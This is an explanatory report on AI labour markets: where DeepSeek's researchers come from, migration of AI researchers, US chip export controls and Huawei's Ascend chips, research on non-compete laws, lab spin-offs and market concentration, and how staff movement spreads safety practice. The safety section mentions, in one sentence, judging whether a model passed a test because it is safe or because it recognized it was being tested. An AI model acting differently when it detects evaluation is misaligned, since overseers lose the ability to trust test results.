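China's labs recruit heavily from a few universities, and some grew out of them. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, began in 2019 as a spin-off from a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, was an undergraduate at Tsinghua. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. ByteDance and Alibaba run programs to hire outstanding new graduates. Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the team behind one of DeepSeek's models was mainly recent graduates of leading universities, doctoral students on internships and people a few years into their careers.

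Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced where DeepSeek's researchers had come from. They used OpenAlex, a free catalog that links papers to their authors' institutions, to look up everyone listed on the company's first five papers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford, published an update that covers seven papers.

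| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People listed on the papers | 223 | 356 |
| People with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five years or more in the United States | 9 | 13 |
| Median citations per person | 249 | 681 |

In the first study, 53 authors had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organization with many institutes, 21 to Peking University, 16 to Tsinghua, and 10 each to Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing universities. The researchers were young but not novices. Their median citation count was somewhat below the 338 for the people listed on a comparable OpenAI paper, but they scored slightly higher on another common measure, which rewards a steady record of cited papers.

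OpenAlex often confuses people who share a name, which is a serious problem with Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. The American institutions in the study include a children's hospital in Boston and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, which are unlikely affiliations for DeepSeek's engineers. The study also lists Liang as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although published accounts place his education and career in China. In October 2024, Priem (2024) of OpenAlex warned users in *recent bugs in name disambiguation* of new errors in matching authors to papers, and expected to fix them in January 2025. Zegart and Johnston collected their data the following month.

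If OpenAlex confused some of DeepSeek's staff with namesakes who had worked abroad, the share who had never left China is even higher than the table shows. But OpenAlex also misses study abroad by people who published nothing while there, which would make the true share lower. The main result, that a leading lab can draw most of its staff from Chinese institutions, would probably hold despite either error. The figures for the small group with long American careers are much less reliable.

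### Who stays in the United States

The Hoover update also found that 70 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, and it treats this as a failure by the United States to keep the people it trains. The sample can't support that conclusion because it includes only people who contributed to a Chinese company's papers. A Chinese researcher who finished a doctorate in California and joined Google would not be counted. To measure how many people stay, a study has to begin with people in the United States.

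*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows 100 researchers who had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. They were drawn from a sample of 675 researchers with papers at that year's NeurIPS conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample of this size, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

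Even a few returnees can matter a great deal. Of the ten, two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. Yang, one of the founders, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and started Moonshot in 2023. The company has since raised more than a billion dollars.

The bigger change is among researchers who never leave China. Chinese institutions employed 11 percent of the NeurIPS authors sampled in 2019 and 28 percent of those sampled in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Over the same period, the share of authors who had taken their first degree in China rose from 29 percent to nearly half. Graduates of Chinese universities also made up a larger share of the sampled researchers at American institutions, rising from 27 percent in 2019 to 38 percent in 2022, according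 to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. China was producing so many more researchers that both countries could employ more of them.

### The 89 percent fall in migration

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. Together, the two percentages show how sudden the change was. If an 80 percent fall left the number at 11 percent of its 2017 level, the year before it stood at

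11% / (1 − 0.80) = 55%

So migration fell by a little under half over several years and then by four-fifths in one.

The accompanying chart shows net flows (arrivals minus departures) of people who have written AI papers or patented AI inventions. A net flow can shrink much faster than the number of arrivals. If 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 500 leave, the net gain is 500. If 800 arrive in a later year and 745 leave, the net gain is 55, which is 89 percent lower even though arrivals fell only 20 percent. The United States was still gaining researchers and still had more of them than any other country.

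The data exclude talent in China, so the 89 percent can't show how many people stopped moving from Beijing to California or how many went back. It depends more on countries such as India, whose large net loss shrank toward the end of the period. The figure for the latest year is also the least reliable, because the data locate people only by their papers and patents, which may appear many months after a move.

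American visa policy has discouraged Chinese researchers in particular. From 2018, Chinese students faced long delays in renewing visas and the threat of an outright ban. In 2020, President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the government linked to China's military. In a 2021 survey of researchers at American universities, 42 percent of those who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the U.S. government. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, although Trump later said they were welcome. That September he imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new applications for the H-1B visa, which many technology companies use to hire foreign staff. The fee mainly affects people who apply from abroad, so Chinese graduates of American universities can usually avoid it.

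The Hoover Institution warns that restrictions on Chinese students may backfire by leading China to train more of its researchers at home. That seems likely, but China's universities were improving anyway, and nobody has measured how much the restrictions contributed.

China also limits the movement of AI researchers, though the evidence comes from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterward that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some research staff. Such limits would make it harder for American labs to recruit these people and for tacit knowledge to spread between the two countries. Nobody has published how many researchers the limits affect.

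### American controls on chips

The United States controls two kinds of exports that matter here. One is finished AI chips. When the first rules took effect in 2022, Nvidia designed weaker versions for China, including the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, using 2.8 million chip-hours. The United States then banned exports of the H800 to China, and Nvidia offered the still weaker H20. In April 2025, the United States began requiring a license for the H20 too, and Nvidia sold none in China the following quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200.

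The other kind covers what a country needs to make its own chips, above all high-bandwidth memory and the advanced lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Without the best lithography machines, the Chinese foundry SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area.

Chinese developers therefore turned to domestic chips, especially Huawei's Ascend series. Their government also pushed them to do this, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes growing mandates for Chinese buyers to use local chips. Huawei can't keep up with the demand, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it has put off selling the chips abroad.

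Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The newest Ascend chip, the 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Its best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects the company's stockpile of foreign parts to run out in 2026. Half of the year's Ascend chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Huawei recommends these chips for reading prompts, where memory speed matters less. If Huawei had to rely entirely on high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories, its output could stay at around 1 percent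 of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips in one very fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a newer system is meant to join 8,192. At that size, distant chips have to share connections, so the software must keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips.

### CANN and the cost of porting

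CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, has the same kinds of layers. An Ascend chip has separate units for multiplying matrices and for other calculations, and a good kernel has to keep both supplied with data. CUDA code doesn't do this, so engineers have to redesign much of it for Ascend.

They also have to work with worse tools. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. According to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, most of the programs that run large models were tuned to CUDA for years, so Huawei had to spend a lot of time adapting them.

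No lab has published a full account of the money or staff time needed to move to Huawei's Ascend chips. In the best-known attempt, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips can now handle a very large training run, though perhaps at a much higher cost than Nvidia's.

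Inference is easier to move to other chips than training is, because the model's parameters no longer change and engineers can tune the software around them. In October 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reports that it works on both companies' hardware. On December 1, DeepSeek added the code it uses on Huawei's chips and said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

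DeepSeek backed this up with measurements from two hours of operation, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. The median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of an answer, and the rest followed at about 138 tokens a second.

These are good speeds for any chip, but the system did not have to process 98,000 tokens for each request. When a user continues a long conversation, DeepSeek reuses stored results for the earlier part. Such results covered 97.2 percent of the input, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article from the Chinese science ministry's newspaper. The number of new tokens in an average request was therefore only about

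98,000 × (1 − 0.972) ≈ 2,700

DeepSeek's storage system contributes as much to the short wait as Huawei's chips do, and DeepSeek has not released all of that system. Another lab that downloads the code would need to do more work to match these speeds.

DeepSeek also said that each chip earned 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour at off-peak prices, according to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026). Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000. At $17 an hour, a chip in constant use would earn that much in about seven weeks, before the cost of electricity, networking and staff. The hourly figure covers only two busy hours, so we can't tell from it what a chip earns over a year, but DeepSeek evidently has a commercial reason to keep using Ascend.

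### One of China's largest data centers

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives a sense of how much computing power Chinese companies can put in one place. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much heat these could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They excluded buildings with little cooling, which probably don't contain AI chips, leaving four. Water vapor and the blurred blades of moving fans suggested that three were running.

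Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. This gave an estimate of roughly 113,000 Ascend chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, which would give Horinger about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate's 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or from about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

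In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still less than a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The campus shows that China's plentiful electricity can't make up for a shortage of good chips. One campus doesn't set the limit for a Chinese model, though, because a lab can spread its work over several sites or rent chips abroad.

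### Two readings of the controls

Supporters of the export controls say the controls hold Chinese labs back, and the production figures strongly support this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so those chips alone would provide about three times the computing power that all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The council also claims that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's estimates also show that China is short of chips, but they are hard to reconcile with that claim, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia will ship this year.

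Critics reply that the controls are creating a rival community of developers. In Arthur's model, people give up their favorite technology only when a rival has a large lead. The controls make Chinese developers switch without such a lead, because they can no longer buy the technology they prefer. Each Chinese engineer who then learns CANN, reports a fault or publishes a kernel makes it a little more useful to the next. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which labs that are short of compute have to get the most out of every Ascend chip, Huawei learns from their problems, and its next chips and software improve. DeepSeek's release fits this pattern, since other companies can now copy solutions that DeepSeek had to find for itself.

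This community might have formed even without the export controls. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, before the United States restricted the company's suppliers and four years before the general ban on advanced chips, and China's government wanted domestic chips anyway. The controls probably helped turn CANN from a minor platform into one that leading labs take seriously, but pressure from Beijing also helped, and nobody can separate the two effects.

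The two readings can also both be right, because they mostly concern different controls. The ban on selling finished chips leads Chinese developers to use Huawei's, while the limits on lithography machines and memory keep Huawei from making enough for all of them. If the United States sold China more Nvidia chips but kept the other limits, Chinese labs would gain computing power at once but have less reason to improve Huawei's CANN software.

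Running trained models on Huawei's Ascend chips could weaken the effect of US export controls even if Huawei never catches up with Nvidia. Zhong Xinlong, an analyst at a research institute under China's industry ministry, told Science and Technology Daily that this would free more powerful chips for training new models. The controls do less harm to a lab that can get only a few thousand Nvidia chips if it doesn't also need those chips to serve customers.

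The shortage of compute has been measured, but the rival community is so far at an early stage. If Chinese labs kept choosing Ascend when they could buy Nvidia's chips at a fair price, that would be a clear sign of lock-in. Epoch AI finds that they still choose Nvidia when they can get it, and DeepSeek has kept its software working on both.

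## What staff movement does to competition

When experienced researchers leave a company, AI development can become either less concentrated or more. Researchers who join rivals or found companies take tacit knowledge with them, so more companies learn to build good models. But the richest companies can outbid everyone else for the same people, which concentrates the knowledge in a few places. The best evidence on how departing staff spread knowledge comes from older industries, and much of it builds on a comparison of two American regions.

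### Silicon Valley and Boston

*Inside-Out* (Saxenian, 1996) compares Silicon Valley in California with the area around Route 128, a highway near Boston. The two regions had about the same number of technology jobs in 1975. Over the next 15 years, Silicon Valley companies added some 150,000 jobs, three times as many as companies around Route 128. By 1990, Silicon Valley had 39 of the country's 100 fastest-growing electronics companies, compared with four around Route 128.

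Saxenian's explanation for the difference is that engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs often and exchanged information with people at other companies, while Boston's big computer makers valued secrecy and loyalty and did most of the work themselves. Costs don't explain the difference, since land and labor were more expensive in Silicon Valley and tax rates were similar. Nor do military orders, which were still growing around Boston when its electronics industry began to decline in 1984.

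One of her examples is the engineering workstation, a powerful desktop computer. Apollo, near Boston, pioneered it in 1980, and by most accounts its machine was better than the one from Sun, a Californian company founded two years later. Apollo's managers had all come from the same Boston computer maker. Like the large companies there, they designed their own processor and an operating system that made their machines incompatible with others. Sun used the existing UNIX system and published its specifications. Apollo fell behind in 1987, and two years later Sun led the industry with more than $3 billion in sales.

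Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, accepted that job changes spread knowledge but thought the law came before the culture of job-hopping. Massachusetts enforced non-compete clauses and California didn't. California adopted its rule in the 1870s, while turning a mixture of Spanish, Mexican and English law into a single code, so nobody designed it to help technology companies, but it solved a problem for them. Each company would like to hire freely from its neighbors while tying down its own staff, but if they all tie down their staff, none can hire from the others. California's rule prevented this, so each company lost people to its rivals but could also hire replacements from them.

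Gilson warned that other regions might not get the same result by copying the rule, because a company that can't keep its knowledge to itself has less reason to develop any. Boston may also have declined because its leading companies made minicomputers, which personal computers were replacing. Boston engineers changed jobs and founded companies too, and Californian employers could hold on to people with deferred pay or sue them over trade secrets. A comparison of two regions can't separate the law's effect from the effects of these other differences.

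### What happened when states changed the rules

A better test compares a state before and after it changes its law. Michigan banned non-compete clauses in 1905 and lifted the ban in March 1985, apparently by accident, when it replaced an old antitrust law. More than 20 pages of legislative analysis never mention the clauses, and local lawyers recalled that the change surprised them.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors from Michigan and ten other states that they classed as not enforcing the clauses. If an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company, they counted a change of employer. By a simple measure, mobility in Michigan rose from 7.18 percent before the change to 8.98 percent after it, but it rose further in the other states, from 7.95 to 10.80 percent:

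Michigan: 8.98 / 7.18 = 1.25

other states: 10.80 / 7.95 = 1.36

Michigan relative to the others: 1.25 / 1.36 = 0.92

Mobility in Michigan was therefore about 8 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as elsewhere. Inventors at Michigan's car companies had begun to move more often, which hid part of the effect. When Marx and colleagues separated these inventors from the rest and adjusted for other differences, such as company size, they estimated that the rate of job changes fell by 19.8 percent. It fell further among inventors in narrow technical fields, probably because most of the employers who could use their skills were competitors. According to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016), technical staff in Michigan also became more likely to switch to another industry, where they earned less.

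The timing is the hardest part of the Michigan evidence to explain. The new law didn't revive clauses signed before 1985, so few inventors should have been bound at first, yet the effect was strongest in the early years. Inventors may not have known that their old clauses were still unenforceable. In a 2023 review of research on non-compete clauses, Starr reports that workers turn down jobs at competitors because of such clauses about as often in states where courts won't enforce them as in states where courts will. A second objection is that several of the ten comparison states enforced reasonable clauses. This matters less, because the method needs states whose rules stayed the same, whatever those rules were.

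In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) scored how easily employers could enforce noncompete agreements in each state from 1991 to 2014, and compared patenting before and after a state's first change in the law. A tightening of average size reduced patenting by 16 to 18 percent, with patents weighted by how often later patents cited them, and the loss lasted at least ten years.

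Employers argue that they invest more in research when staff can't take the results to a rival. Johnson and colleagues found that companies did invest more in intangible assets such as research when staff movement was restricted, but they obtained fewer patents. Patents that built on other companies' work fell twice as much as those that didn't, which suggests that less knowledge was moving between companies.

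Patents fell even for drugs and medical devices, where companies patent almost everything because rivals can easily copy a product. This suggests that companies were inventing less, not just keeping more secrets. Johnson and colleagues also found that the lost work did not simply move to other states. They estimate that if every state tightened its law by the average amount, patents would fall by 23 percent, slightly more than the estimate for a single state.

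Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, studied similar changes in state law and also found that innovation fell. In a later article, they estimated that company patents fell by about 14 percent within five years, and by 32 percent in young fields, which include much of modern software. The share of inventors changing employers fell by 31 percent.

Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement of noncompete clauses reduced the number of new companies, while Reinmuth and Rockall found little effect. One of the few results that bear directly on concentration comes from Florida, which made the clauses much easier to enforce in 1996. Starr reports that large companies' share of new establishments and jobs rose afterward.

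These are the strongest causal findings on staff movement, because the laws changed for reasons that mostly had little to do with the inventors. They show that making it harder for people to leave their employers reduces both job changes and patents. They provide much less evidence about which companies end up with the best people when everyone is free to leave.

### Why the richest companies can outbid the rest

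A good researcher is worth more to a company that spends more on compute. If a researcher finds a way to do the same work with 1 percent less computing power, a lab that spends $10 billion a year on compute saves $100 million, while one that spends $100 million saves $1 million. The larger lab could therefore offer a salary the smaller one couldn't afford and still profit from the hire. Because staff are free to leave, the smaller lab can't use a contract to stop them from accepting.

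Even well-funded start-ups lose founders to such offers, though founders can resist for a while because they own much of their company and may care about its purpose. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Meta reportedly tried to buy it the next year and then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started in 2025, lost two of its founders to OpenAI in January 2026.

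### Companies founded by leavers

The table lists some of the best-known AI companies whose founders came from leading labs or large technology companies.

| Company | Founded | Where founders had worked | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | Became a leading lab; listed on the stock market in 2026 |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Google | Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders in 2024 |
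| Inflection | 2022 | DeepMind and elsewhere | Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | Google, OpenAI | Amazon hired many of its staff in 2024 |
| Essential AI | 2023 | Google, Adept | Nvidia hired its team in 2026 |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere | Became part of SpaceX |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | Still a separate company in August 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI and elsewhere | Lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025 |
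| Reflection AI | 2024 | DeepMind | Still a separate company in August 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | OpenAI and elsewhere | Lost two founders to OpenAI in 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | DeepMind | Still a separate company in August 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google | Began with Google as an investor |

Of the seven companies founded by 2023, larger companies bought one and hired the founders or much of the staff of four others. Only Anthropic and Mistral remained independent with their own research teams. The list contains famous companies and leaves out those that closed quietly, so it doesn't give a true survival rate. The younger companies have also had less time to attract a buyer.

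Anthropic is the best evidence that people who leave an AI company can create a real competitor. A small group left OpenAI, and within a few years their company was using about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI and taking business from it. But Anthropic is a single case, and it started when training a leading model cost far less than it does now. It also later found investors that owned enormous data centers.

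A new company today starts much further behind. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Nolan reports that it raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a $5.1 billion valuation. That $1.1 billion would have covered about ten days of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with that much money can do serious research, but it can't copy the leading labs' methods at the same scale. It needs a cheaper approach or a partner with a lot of chips.

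### Cloud companies' stakes in new labs

A partner of this kind can also be a founder's former employer. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company will work on AI for science and engineering, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that Google will invest in the company and provide its cloud services.

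Dean said that outside Google he could make decisions that were not purely in a company's financial interest. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Google no longer directs the founders' work, but it will share in any profits and collect rent for the computers. The company's independence will depend on terms such as Google's voting rights and whether Discovery Loop may rent chips elsewhere.

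Larger labs have similar ties. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues note in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner and agreed to use Amazon's chips. Court documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, when OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

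In January 2025, FTC staff reported that such deals required labs to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. Some of the investment therefore returns to the investor as revenue, even if the lab loses money. The investor also gains if the lab succeeds.

Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers don't necessarily give them control. Britain's competition authority decided in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic also rents computers from several suppliers, so no single one can easily stop its work. Without such investors, it might never have become large enough to compete with OpenAI or Google. Cloud companies have thus helped increase competition between models while still owning most of the computers.

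A lab with only one supplier is in a weaker position, especially when chips are scarce. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's computers can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. In a shortage, a cloud company has to choose between supplying its own lab and supplying its customers. Few companies founded by departing staff can avoid that risk. xAI built its own data centers, and Mistral announced one in France in 2025, but Safe Superintelligence chose Google's TPUs. Less is known about who supplies Ineffable and Reflection than about how much money they have raised.

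### How often the lead changes

If staff movement and cheap access to knowledge are keeping the market open, no company should stay in front for long. The OECD measures this with what it calls the AI economic frontier, the best performance a customer can buy at each price. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, introduced the measure. It combines each model's results on common benchmarks into a single score:

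quality = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

Each q is a model's result on one kind of test, and each w is the weight of that kind. The price is what a developer pays per token to use the model through the cloud. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good for less money. Suppose model A scores 80 and costs $10 per million tokens, B scores 60 and costs $1, and C scores 55 and costs $2. A and B are on the frontier, but C isn't, because B is better and cheaper.

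The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stays there for only a few months. The OECD found that quality-adjusted prices of language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Both results suggest strong competition. But model B's maker counts as being on this frontier even though model A is much better, so the OECD's eight developers may not all be frontier labs. Different tests or weights could also change which developers are on the list.

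Demirer and colleagues used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud to study which models customers used. In 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point. The ten most popular models at the end of the period had held 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months before the period ended.

However, the models in use change faster than the companies that supply them. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, most of its users came from older versions of Sonnet. In Microsoft's data, more than half of companies used a single model in a given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90 percent of their work. OpenRouter probably makes the market look more changeable than it is, because it is designed to make switching easy. Some of the paper's authors work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access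 to models.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models also limit what a leading lab can charge. Demirer and colleagues found them about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. But they handled less than 30 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, so customers must value something the benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability.

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they had trailed by about four months, slightly more than in October 2025. The average gap on its combined benchmark index was eight points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On December 3, 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the lag at about three months for the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and about six for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.

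Raschka used different scores, from Artificial Analysis, so the lag hasn't necessarily shrunk since the middle of the year. Both estimates compare open models only with closed ones that customers can use, so the labs' unreleased models may be further ahead.

Staff movement can't be the main reason for such a short lag. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Of these, DeepSeek has the most closely studied workforce, and few of its staff had long careers in the United States. Developers can also gain knowledge without hiring, by reading published papers or by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, a method called distillation.

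### A changing lead in a concentrated market

A market can change leaders often and still belong to a few companies. Suppose five labs take turns in front. Each month, the leader has 60 percent of sales and the other four have 10 percent each, so the HHI is always

60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000

After five months, each lab has led once and has an average share of 20 percent. The HHI for the whole period is 5 × 20², or 2,000, which is still above the regulators' threshold of 1,800. Customers benefit from the rivalry because each lab has to improve to regain the lead, but it is no easier for a sixth company to enter the market.

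The lead in AI development seems to change every few months among companies that own or rent huge amounts of compute, while newcomers without it mostly work for those companies, rent compute from them or supply cheaper models. In Zeki's data, most people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which fits this pattern. Their moves may help those labs keep up with one another without creating new ones.

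Nobody has shown that staff moves cause changes in which lab leads. Labs release their models at different times, so they would overtake one another even if no one changed jobs. A lab that is already improving also finds it easier to recruit. The counts of start-ups, the OECD's frontier and the lag of open-weight models describe the market but don't measure what staff movement contributed to it.

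A change in the law could provide a better test. If Britain adopted the proposed three-month limit on non-compete clauses, economists could compare DeepMind's researchers there with researchers in California before and after the change, much as Marx and colleagues did with Michigan. They could see whether the British researchers who left sooner founded more companies or just moved to the richest labs sooner.

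## What staff movement does to safety practice

Researchers who change employers also take their knowledge of how to make models safe with them. The lab they join may learn better ways to test for dangerous abilities, while the lab they leave may lose the people who ran its tests. Staff can also put pressure on a company without leaving, because it needs their work and wants to hire more people like them. The studies of inventors and state laws measured patents and new companies rather than safety, so most of the evidence on these effects comes from individual cases.

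### Methods that travel with people

Anthropic is the best-known case of a group taking safety research to a new company. Its founders quit OpenAI to start it in 2021, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). One of them, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of research. In 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a model on human preferences. People compare two of the model's attempts at a task, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is rewarded for attempts that the second scores highly. Anthropic used this method to train its early assistants. Another founder, Chris Olah, led OpenAI's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and continued it at Anthropic.

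Anyone could read the 2017 paper, so the training method could have spread even if nobody had changed jobs. Personal experience matters more for tasks such as judging whether a model passed a test because it is safe or because it recognized the test. Several people have carried such experience between labs. Jan Leike, who also worked on the 2017 paper, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and later to Anthropic. Neel Nanda worked with Olah at Anthropic and then led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its work on severe risks. Nobody has measured how much any of these moves changed the new employer's practice.

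Safety frameworks are easier to trace because companies publish them. Under Anthropic's first framework, for example, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against theft and misuse before release.

| Date | Company | Framework | Nearest government event |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Six weeks before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain |
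| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | About six weeks after the Bletchley summit |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Four days before the Seoul summit |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (a draft) | Separate documents | The Paris summit |

Staff movement helps explain the first framework. Anthropic developed it with advice from a nonprofit, now called METR, that tests models for dangerous abilities. The nonprofit's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, as had several of Anthropic's founders.

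Staff movement explains the later frameworks less well. OpenAI's came from a team under Aleksander Madry, who had joined from MIT rather than Anthropic and could read Anthropic's policy online. Governments were also asking for such documents. Britain had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit. Four large American ones did so within days of that deadline, and staff moves are unlikely to explain why all four published at nearly the same time. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, which are far from the American labs' hiring market, also published frameworks.

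The dates suggest that people who had left OpenAI helped start the practice, and that it spread through imitation and government pressure. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a framework whether or not their staff want one.

A company can also weaken its framework without dropping it. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it fails to control their risks. Counting frameworks shows how many companies have adopted one, but it is weak evidence of how carefully each company tests its models.

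### When safety staff leave

The resignations at OpenAI in 2024 are the strongest evidence that departures can weaken a company's safety work. In July 2023, OpenAI had set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had come second to new products and that his group had struggled to get computing power.

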